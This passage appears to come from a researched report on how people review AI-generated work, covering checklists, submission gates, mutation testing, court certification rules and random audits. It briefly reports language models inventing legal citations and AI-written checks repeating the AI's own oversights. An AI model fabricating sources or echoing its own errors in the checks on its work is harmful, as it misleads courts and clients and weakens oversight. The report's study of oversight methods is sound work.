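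It is hard to tell whether requiring people to give reasons makes them think. Fischer and Schraffenberger note in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure how engaged a decision-maker is, and they propose a questionnaire. The questionnaire would be useful for research, but people's own reports may not match their performance, as the helpfulness ratings of the combined questions suggest.

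Another approach shows people how much they have taken from the AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor with a side panel that shows how closely a draft resembles the AI's text. Four students tried it. Some used it to limit their borrowing, while one concluded that they could rely on the AI more. The panel doesn't measure correctness, so it has little bearing on whether reviewers catch errors.

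### Completing a partial explanation

A partial explanation gives the AI's answer and some of its reasoning, and the reviewer has to work out the rest. For example, a full explanation of a suggested route might list the length of every stretch of road, while a partial one would list only some and leave the reviewer to look up the others.

De Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants got suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

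So leaving a gap did not help in itself, because any extra thinking it caused helped less than the missing information would have. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made errors quick to see. A full explanation probably makes a path easier to check, and removing part of the explanation takes away some of that benefit.

However, full explanations don't always help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The difference may be that a path or a spelling gives the reviewer something definite to check, whereas a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing.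 Partial explanations might compare more favorably with full ones when the full ones are persuasive prose, but we can't tell from the studies of paths and spelling.

Reviewers also have to be able to work out what a partial explanation leaves out. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. If this holds elsewhere, partial explanations will work least well on the items reviewers find hardest, which are often the ones where they most need to catch an error.

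### Weighing rival hypotheses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller criticises existing cognitive forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision. Miller proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the AI helps people weigh the evidence for and against different answers without recommending one.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Most participants had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

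Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people's readiness to say yes did. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates this readiness from the ability to tell true cases from false ones. It uses two rates: H, the share of true themes to which a person says yes, and F, the share of false themes to which they say yes. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

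c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling the cases apart. (It is unrelated to the d in the cost-benefit rule.) A lower c means that they need less evidence before saying yes.

In an invented example, two people each judge 100 puzzles, half of which contain the theme.

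| | Cautious person | Ready person |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when the theme is there | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Says yes when it is not there | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Right answers out of 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Ability, d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | −0.51 |

The two people are equally accurate and equally able, but the cautious person misses 20 themes and reports 5 that aren't there, while the ready person misses 5 and reports 20 that aren't there. If "yes" meant that a file incriminated a suspect, the ready person would make four times as many false accusations.

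| Design in the experiment | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

These changes are much smaller than the gap in the example. If the cautious person's threshold fell by 0.34, they would say yes to about 72% of true themes instead of 60%, and to about 17% of false ones instead of 10%.

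It isn't clear that the change, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, does harm. People were cautious without AI, so a lower threshold for saying "yes" moved them towards neutral, and whether that is good depends on which mistake is worse. "Yes" meant that the theme was present, not that the AI was right, so a lower threshold is not the same as overreliance. If the simulated AI happened to say "yes" too often, people who simply followed it would show the same change.

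The case for leaving out the recommendation is also weaker than it first appears. The threshold was only 0.10 higher with evidence alone than with a recommendation alone, and the standard errors were about 0.06, so chance could easily produce that difference. Without a recommendation, people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9 and were not significantly more accurate overall. Benk and Miller add that experts were just as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

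Tools for exploring other interpretations did not prevent the change when people also saw a recommendation. Designers who want to combine the approaches should therefore probably hide the recommendation until reviewers have weighed the rival answers. This is difficult with a finished report or program, which is itself a recommendation, but a tool could still present evidence for and against individual claims in it.

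### When an AI writes the questions

Every new plan needs its own questions, and an AI can write them in seconds. In the experiment on plans, GPT-4o wrote the answer options for the assumptions questions, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template.

The AI's options varied in quality. One option for the product-review plan refers to a 300-word limit, which the task did not mention. The news article was about new research on when Anne Frank died, and one irrelevant step in its plan was to emphasise her resilience and the importance of her diary. Both options for that step read like reasons to keep it. One says that no summary of Anne Frank is complete without her diary's global impact. A careful reviewer might recognise this as a doubtful assumption, but another could tick it and feel reassured.

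GPT-4o also wrote the options one step at a time, so no question was about a step missing from the plan. Participants could find the missing action items through these questions only because an option for another step happened to mention them.

An AI that questions its own work may repeat its own oversights. If it left action items out of the plan, its questions may not cover them either. The diagnosis trial had a similar problem in reverse, when the AI repeated the doctors' answers. It is probably safer to generate the questions from the original request before the model receives the plan, and to use a different model if possible. The experiment on plans tested neither precaution, but an organisation could do so by counting how often the questions expose planted errors.

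A more basic objection to AI-written questions is that an AI that can ask about a missing step could instead report that the step is missing, or add it. A direct warning would take less of the reviewer's time than a question that hints at the answer. Questions make more sense when the answer depends on information that the reviewer has and the AI lacks. In the shop example, an AI can work out that Sunday opening depends on staff being willing to work, but perhaps only the manager knows whether they are.

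## Blocking submission until specified checks are done

A submission gate blocks AI-generated work from being submitted until the reviewer has recorded specified checks as done. Unlike questions about the AI's reasoning, which prompt the reviewer to think, a gate requires evidence that the reviewer carried them out.

A gate's designer has to decide what triggers it, what evidence it accepts, who can override it and what it records. The table shows these choices for two gates. One is a hospital prescribing alert that Strom and Schinnar trialled and describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). The other is an invented gate for an AI-written program that takes bookings for a rehearsal room.

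| | Prescribing alert | Booking program |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clinician orders warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots) for a patient on a certain antibiotic, or the reverse | Someone tries to merge the AI's code |
| Evidence accepted | For a warfarin order, the clinician has cancelled the antibiotic | Three test cases with expected results, all of which the code passes |
| Override | A call to the pharmacist, or a statement that the antibiotic is to prevent one type of pneumonia | A second engineer, who must give a reason |
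| Record | Whether the clinician orders the drug again within ten minutes | The tests, their results, the times and any override |

### A hard stop on prescribing

Patients who take warfarin with this antibiotic are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some kept prescribing them together. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to receive either the alert or the usual phone call. The alert stated that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

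Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have set off the alert. The effect declined after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

However, the 57% counts every abandoned order as a success, including orders for drugs the patient needed. The researchers looked for such cases every month and found four. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a preventive treatment never got it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the late or missed treatment could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether withholding the alert from the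 control group was ethical.

The alert delayed needed treatment for four of the 52 patients in the alert group whose orders triggered it, or about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had counted the bleeds among patients who received both drugs.

The delays happened even though a phone call would have released the order. The brief does not explain why, but a clinician who reads "completely prohibited" may give up, and then nothing reminds anyone that the patient is still untreated. A safer design would keep each blocked item on a list until someone cancels or releases it.

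Harm of this kind seems to be uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, reports that almost all of them found better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit there. In one exception, wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously". Strom gave the example of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, being prescribed to a pregnant woman.

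A prescribing alert also has the advantage that the software can look up which drugs a patient takes and detect the dangerous combination itself. A gate on an AI-written report usually has to rely on what the reviewer enters.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence is stronger the harder it is to produce without doing the check.

| Evidence | Quickest way to fake it | What software can confirm |
|---|---|---|
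| A ticked box | One click | Someone clicked |
| A typed reason | A stock phrase, or a sentence from the AI's own text | The box contains text |
| A quoted source line | Searching the source for a matching phrase and reading nothing else | The source contains those words |
| A test that runs and can fail | Running the program and copying its output as the "expected" result | The program gives the expected result |

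The cost-benefit rule shows how much the grade matters. In the earlier example, a check took five minutes and saved the reviewer an expected 50 seconds of repairs. If reviewers care only about their own time, a gate will get them to do the check only if faking the evidence takes more than four minutes and ten seconds. Ticking a box takes a second, and typing a stock phrase takes perhaps fifteen. Finding a plausible line to quote might take a minute or two. Writing a proper test could take the full five minutes, but only if the reviewer can't run the program first and copy the answer.

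Many reviewers care about more than saving time, and ticking a box can still usefully remind them to do a check. Stronger evidence that a check was done takes honest reviewers longer to produce. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) showed six Danish eye doctors a prototype that asked them, among other things, to justify their decisions when using an AI system. The doctors thought such steps might keep them focused through the day but worried about how long they would take. They disagreed about whether the steps would improve their diagnoses, which the study did not measure.

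### Checklists in medicine

Most of the experimental evidence on required checks comes from medicine, where people usually show they have done the checks by completing a checklist. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of an on-screen checklist called SLOW. It prompted doctors and medical students to ask whether they were sure, what information was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Participants worked through ten written cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half of them had to complete the checklist after each case before they could continue.

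The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval suggests the checklist is unlikely to improve scores by more than about half a case. The checklist group took only about 11 seconds longer per case, also not a significant difference, so O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people "simply rapidly clicked through the options".

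In separate interviews, doctors and students thought aloud while using the checklist. They liked it, and some reconsidered a case. An interviewer was listening, whereas the people in the trial used a web page alone.

The trial is too weak to rule out a small benefit. About 300 people started it, but only 76 gave usable answers (the paper's tables list 74), and the researchers had wanted 168. A checklist may also have been unable to help with some of the cases. Only one participant solved the case that required using a base rate, which is how common a disease is. Asking "Sure?" won't teach someone how to use a base rate. O'Sullivan and Schofield, however, say the cases needed no advanced knowledge.

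Teaching people to use cognitive forcing strategies on their own has not clearly worked either. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, while 46 others had that time for private study. Both groups took a computer-based exam more than three weeks later.

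| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was significant. The researchers did not randomise the students, and with so few controls they could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points. Nothing in the exam required students to use what they had learned, so the study tested whether people remember a strategy, not whether blocking submission works. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes more successful training. In a randomised trial, mental health professionals trained to recognise such errors made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children.

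Surgical checklists have been more influential. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced it at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when hospitals across the province adopted such checklists.

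| | Haynes and colleagues: 8 hospitals | Urbach and colleagues: 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not significant) |

Both studies compare hospitals with their own past, so other changes could have affected the results. The Ontario figures are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving at the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their risk of death was already lower and about 61% of them had day surgery, compared with about 10% in the other study.

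Another possible reason is that the eight hospitals changed more of what people did. Each had a local project leader and received feedback on its weak points. The share of patients who got all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked, such as timely antibiotics and sponge counts, rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, almost all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, casts doubt on those self-reported figures.

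Checklist items can be recorded as done when the team skipped them. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared records with videos of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off a 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The records showed 89% of the items as done, but the videos showed that the team had covered only 47%. For the eight items due just before the first cut, the figures were 95% and 47%, and the team typically spent about 40 seconds on them.

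The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they missed any checks made silently. But the pattern of ticks is still suspicious. In 31 of the operations, the nurse always ticked the same 12 of the 15 pre-anaesthesia items. In the other 14 operations, the nurse never ticked five of those same items, most of which concerned the anaesthetist's work. People who record each check as they make it would probably leave a more uneven record, so the nurses may have been ticking items in blocks.

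The surgical evidence therefore gives some support for doing the checks, but little for just ticking them off. It also can't show what a software block would add, because nothing prevents a surgeon from carrying on if the team doesn't stop for the checklist.

### A gate for a booking program

Software makes stronger evidence possible, because a computer can run a test and see whether the program passes. Suppose an AI has written the booking program for the rehearsal room, which is open all night. The gate requires test cases for an empty list, a clock change and two simultaneous bookings, and works as follows:

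1. The reviewer reads the original request and enters an input and an expected result for each case.
2. The software confirms that the inputs fit the cases. For example, the second one must involve a night when the clocks change. It then locks the entries and records the time.
3. Only then does it run the AI's code.
4. If a result differs from the expected one, the code stays blocked until someone fixes it, or until the reviewer corrects the expected result and explains why. The record keeps both versions.

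| Case | Input | Expected result | What a faulty program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | There are no bookings, and Ana asks for 10:00 to 11:00 | Ana gets the room | Crashes while looking for the previous booking |
| Clock change | Someone has the room for two hours from 0:30 on the night the clocks go back, and Ben asks for an hour from the second 1:45 | Ben gets the room | Refuses Ben |
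| Simultaneous bookings | Cara and Dev both ask for 10:00 to 11:00 at the same moment | One gets the room, and the other learns that it is taken | Gives it to both |

The clock change is the easiest to get wrong. In Britain, the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00, so a two-hour booking from 0:30 ends when they show 1:30 for the second time. A program that adds two hours to the clock reading keeps the room until 2:30, an hour too long.

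A reviewer who saw "booked until 2:30" first might well accept it, since half past midnight plus two hours looks like half past two. In this small example of answer-first review, reviewers have to write down their own answer before seeing the program's output, so they are more likely to notice the extra hour and can't just copy the output.

In the simultaneous test, the fault appears when both requests check the list before the program has saved either booking. If the test sends Dev's request after Cara's booking is complete, even the faulty program will pass. So the test has to pause Cara's request just after it checks the list, start Dev's, and then let Cara's continue.

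### Grading the tests with mutation testing

A reviewer can still satisfy the gate with weak tests. A test that checks only whether the program gives an answer, right or wrong, will pass almost any program that doesn't crash. Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool takes a program that passes all its tests and introduces one small fault, such as deleting a line or changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected the fault. The tool then restores the program and tries another fault.

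Mutation score = faults noticed ÷ (faults made − faults that change nothing)

The subtraction is needed because some alterations don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them. Suppose the AI has corrected the booking program, and the tool inserts six faults into it.

| Deliberate fault | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Delete the line that handles an empty list | Empty list |
| Delete the adjustment for the clock change | Clock change |
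| Delete the check for overlapping bookings | Simultaneous bookings |
| Delete the lock that makes requests take turns | Simultaneous bookings |
| Refuse a booking that starts exactly when another ends | None |
| Refuse a booking that ends exactly when another starts | None |

All six faults change the program's behavior, and the tests catch four of them, so the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The two missed faults show that no test covers back-to-back bookings. The gate could require a minimum score, but turning each missed fault into a question for the reviewer may be more useful, such as "If one band finishes at 11:00, may the next start at 11:00?" The reviewer may know that the room needs ten minutes for cleaning, which the AI could not have known.

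Mutation testing has a serious weakness because it evaluates tests on the assumption that the program is correct. Suppose a reviewer copied the wrong finishing time of 2:30 from the faulty program as the expected result. The test would pass on that program and fail whenever a deliberate fault changed the time, so it would score well despite expecting the wrong answer. A high score therefore means little unless the expected results came from somewhere other than the program.

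The method also takes computing time and some human work. If the tests take ten seconds to run and the tool creates 500 faults, testing them all takes about 83 minutes. Someone may then have to decide which of the faults the tests missed really change the program's behaviour.

### Failures that nobody listed

A gate covers only the failures that someone thought to list. The booking program could pass all three tests and still keep the room blocked after a customer cancels, or show one customer another's phone number. Mutation testing won't find these problems if the code that should prevent them is missing, because it only alters existing code.

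If the listed cases cover 60% of the faults that AI-written code tends to have, and the tests find 90% of those, the gate will catch 54% of all faults. Better tests could raise this to 60% at most. Going higher would require a longer list or reviewers who look beyond it. A reviewer who has just watched three tests pass may be less likely to look further, though none of the studies above measured this.

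Adding a case after every incident makes the list take longer to complete for every program, including those the new case has nothing to do with. The gate could avoid some of this by requiring a case only where it is relevant, for example the clock-change test only when the code handles dates. It could also require one case that the reviewer chooses specifically for the program. The software can reject a case that repeats the standard three, though it can't judge whether a new one is good.

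### When an AI fills in the evidence

An AI system can tick boxes, write reasons, find quotations and produce tests in seconds. Once reviewers can have an AI system fill in the whole form, even a submitted test is no longer evidence that a person has thought about the work.

The stronger grades keep some value even when an AI writes them, because software can confirm them, whereas a ticked box or typed reason from an AI adds almost nothing. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source, and running an AI-written test can still reveal faults. An organisation that cares only about finding faults may not mind that no human was involved.

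However, AI-written tests, like AI-written questions, can repeat the AI's oversights. If the AI leaves the clock change out of both the code and the expected result, both will give 2:30 and the test will pass. As with the questions, a different model should write the tests from the original request, without seeing the code.

The reviewer could then confirm just the three expected results, which takes less effort than reading the program. But the reviewer would still be checking AI output, and could approve three lines without reading them as easily as a whole program. The record should at least show which entries an AI wrote, so nobody later mistakes them for a person's work.

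### Lawyers' certificates

Courts have started to require attestations from people who use AI. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them in filings. In November 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit posted a rule requiring lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can penalise violations by striking out the document, dismissing the appeal, or making the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

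Some state courts acted earlier. LaGrone (2026) reported in June that Florida's Supreme Court had adopted a similar rule (*Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Connecticut's rule also covers AI-generated evidence, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* mentions penalties that could end a case.

A certificate takes seconds to sign, so it is weak evidence that anyone checked. It works mainly through the threat of punishment, which raises the reviewer's own loss from a missed error (L in the cost-benefit rule). The threat is more credible in court than in most workplaces, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes.

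Even so, the prospect of punishment has not always been enough. Writing on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026, Masnick describes lawyers caught citing fake cases who then filed a corrected brief containing more. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of them, who was not fined, said the brief had arrived at the last minute. A certificate would not have given that lawyer time to check it.

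A lawyer who uses one AI tool to check another's citations still has to open the cases, because the checking tool can hallucinate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

It is hard to tell whether fabricated citations have become rarer. The best-known count is a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, who told the ABA Journal that cases worldwide had decreased in 2026. The database's running total shows how fast cases were added, but it can't directly show a decline.

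| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2025 | 160 | – |
| Late September 2025 | 376 | About 77 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | About 144 |

The July figure comes from a press headline listed on Charlotin's site, the September figure from Paoli (2025), *LexisNexis exec says it's a matter of time*, and the latest from Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The rate of additions was nearly twice as high in the final period as in the summer of 2025. It could still have peaked early in that period and then fallen, as Charlotin's statement implies, but that can't be confirmed from these totals.

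Cases in Britain show no obvious slowdown. Lee's (2026) tracker of suspected and confirmed cases rose from 76 in early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). All these counts include only errors that someone noticed, so they depend on how hard people look. They also don't show the rate per AI-assisted filing, which could be falling even while the number of cases rises.

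If there was a decline, certification probably contributed little to it. Charlotin attributes it to greater awareness and better models, and the Tenth Circuit posted its rule only in late November, with penalties starting in 2027. A fairer test would compare similar courts with and without a certification rule over the same months.

Courts could also ask for stronger evidence by having the filing system require a link and a quoted passage for every citation. Software could then confirm that the case exists and contains those words. Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker. The requirement would stop most invented cases, but not false descriptions of real ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of a firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer then filed a new version that removed the quotation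 marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The cases were real, so a check that they existed would have passed both versions.

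## Random deep audits and planted errors

Most workplaces have no opposing lawyers to look for mistakes, so an organisation that wants reviewers to expect that the mistakes they miss will be found has to check for them itself. It can run random deep audits or plant known mistakes and see whether reviewers find them.

### How an audit works

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI-written letters a week, each telling a customer what an insurer will pay. An audit could run as follows:

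1. The reviewers approve, correct or reject every letter.
2. Only then does software draw a random sample, which includes rejected letters as well as approved ones.
3. An auditor who had no part in the review gets the AI's original letter and the customer's file, but not the reviewer's verdict, and does the whole review again.
4. The auditor compares the two verdicts. If they differ, a third person decides which is right.
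5. The reviewer soon hears the result, including where in the file the error showed, and the team counts which kinds of error get through.

If the software drew the sample before the review, reviewers who found out which letters were in it could check only those carefully. The draw should be random. Auditors who pick suspicious letters find more errors per hour, but they can't tell from those letters how many errors get through overall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors choose much of the work by judgement and a portion at random. It also bars them from auditing work they contributed to or supervised.

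Hiding the first verdict keeps the auditor from anchoring on it, as in answer-first review. The audit also has to be deep, because a spot check misses most errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some with one planted wrong figure. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the errors. A person who spot-checks one figure in a letter has the same problem.

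*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a person reviewed each sampled output, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defect was found. A team can use these records to see which kind of review let an error through and change that kind of review, instead of just telling people to be more careful.

### Penalising the missed error or the missing check

The cost-benefit rule shows how much an audit would have to matter to a reviewer. Let a be the share of items that auditors re-examine, and F the penalty, in minutes of the reviewer's time, when an audit finds an error the reviewer missed. Leaving aside any other loss to the reviewer, checking pays when

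p × d × a × F > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds every error (d = 1), the AI is wrong on 2% of items, and auditors re-examine 5%. Only one item in 1,000 is then both wrong and audited, so the penalty F for one missed error has to be worth 5,000 minutes, or about two weeks' work (83 hours).

The auditor can instead ask which figure in the file the reviewer compared with the letter, and what they found. A reviewer who skipped the check fails this audit whether or not the AI was right, so the rule no longer depends on p and d. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when a × F > c. A penalty of 100 minutes is enough, so having to redo a morning's letters would be enough.

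| Share of items the AI gets wrong | Penalty needed for a missed error | Penalty needed for a missing check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 2% | 5,000 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 0.2% | 50,000 minutes | 100 minutes |

The gap widens as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a related result, that paying people for accuracy stops motivating effort as the AI becomes more accurate. It proposes an auditing method that keeps some human effort worthwhile at a finite cost, however good the AI is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses an economic model to show that rewarding visible checking makes it less attractive to pass on AI work unchecked. Both results are theoretical.

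Auditing the check works only if the evidence is hard to fake. The note "Checked against the file" doesn't show that anyone checked, but an auditor can verify a specific note such as "excess is £250 on page 3 of the policy, but the letter deducts £200". AI systems can produce specific notes too, and *Comprehension Audits* deals with this by proposing that people at companies that build AI be questioned face to face. The people responsible for a piece of AI-written research would explain it to independent auditors, much as in a thesis defence. They could use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions, and they would get too little notice to cram. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it. The meeting could last up to 90 minutes, which is reasonable for a major experiment but too long for a letter.

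A heavier penalty for careless review can also reduce auditing without reducing carelessness. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) takes this "paradox of penalties" from inspection games, the branch of game theory about checks that take resources. The paradox arises when auditors, too, weigh their time and check only when they expect to find something. A heavier penalty at first makes reviewers more careful, so auditors find less and check less often, and reviewers then become as careless as before. The paper's model has an AI system in the reviewer's place, but the same reasoning applies to people. An organisation can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it when audits find nothing.

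### How soon an audit finds something

Suppose ten errors a week get past the reviewers and auditors re-examine 5% of items. The chance that all ten are outside the sample is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the audit has a 40% chance of finding at least one. Over four weeks, with 40 missed errors, the chance rises to 87%. If auditors find only 70% of the errors in the items they re-examine, the chances fall to 30% for one week and 76% for four.

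If reviewers of the insurance letters missed ten errors a week, they would be catching half of the 20 faulty letters. Auditors re-examining about 50 approved letters a week would find one missed error every two weeks on average, or one per 100 letters. That is a lot of work to remove one mistake, but audits are useful because they show managers how well the reviewing is working and because expecting an audit changes how reviewers work.

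Random deep audits are slow even as a way to measure the error rate. If four weeks of audits find two errors in 200 approved letters, the best estimate is that 1% of approved letters are wrong, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. Finding no errors in 200 would still be compatible with a rate of about 1.5%. A team may therefore have to wait months to learn whether a new checklist has helped.

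Random audits reveal common failures much faster than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits* calculates that nine random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and that 45 audits do so if 5% would. At the 1% rate in the insurance example, it takes about 230. Skipped checks are usually much more common than missed errors, so another advantage of auditing the check is that it takes fewer audits to find a failure.

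### Whether expecting an audit changes behaviour

The best field evidence on audits comes from Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Olken measured theft by comparing what each village reported spending with engineers' independent estimates of what its road had cost to build. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. According to Olken's 2005 working paper, that was more than enough to pay for the audits. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

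This is strong evidence that people respond to audits, but it doesn't show that a 5% sample works. The villages in the comparison group already faced a 4% chance of an audit, and more of their money went missing. The experiment was also about deliberate theft, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong letter may have tried to read it properly.

However, a village builds one road, while a reviewer handles many items and so is more likely to be audited at least once. Someone who skips every check on 100 letters in a week has a 99% chance that at least one will come up in a 5% sample. If auditors ask to see the check, that reviewer is in nearly the same position as the villages that were certain of an audit. If auditors penalise only missed errors, the chance of being caught that week is about 10%, because only two of the 100 letters are wrong.

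*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of this kind when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

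A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, whichever group they were in, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. *Comprehension Audits* predicts that audits will motivate people, citing work by Mosier's group on people who see themselves as accountable. The experiment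 with pilots is a reason for caution, since an employer can't make people feel accountable just by imposing an audit.

The accountability experiments are also evidence against a strong version of the bias account, which holds that people can't correct an influence they don't notice. At least some automation bias seems to lessen when people expect to be held accountable for their decisions.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

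Auditors can find the errors that reviewers missed only by redoing the work. Whoever plants an error already knows what it is, so they can tell whether a reviewer missed it without a second examination. The tests with Anthropic's dangerous command and the faulty writing plans both used planted errors to measure how well people review.

Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a batch of 1,000 letters, and the reviewers find 8 of them and 6 natural ones. They found 40% of the planted errors. If they also found 40% of the natural ones, then

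natural errors in total = 6 ÷ (8 ÷ 20) = 15

and nine remain. Chance alone makes this rough. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would put the total between about 9 and 31.

The estimate also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, which is usually its weakest assumption. In a programming experiment described below, people fixed 75% of the planted defects in one task and 8% in another. Someone who had found six natural errors would estimate a total of 8 using the first rate and 75 using the second.

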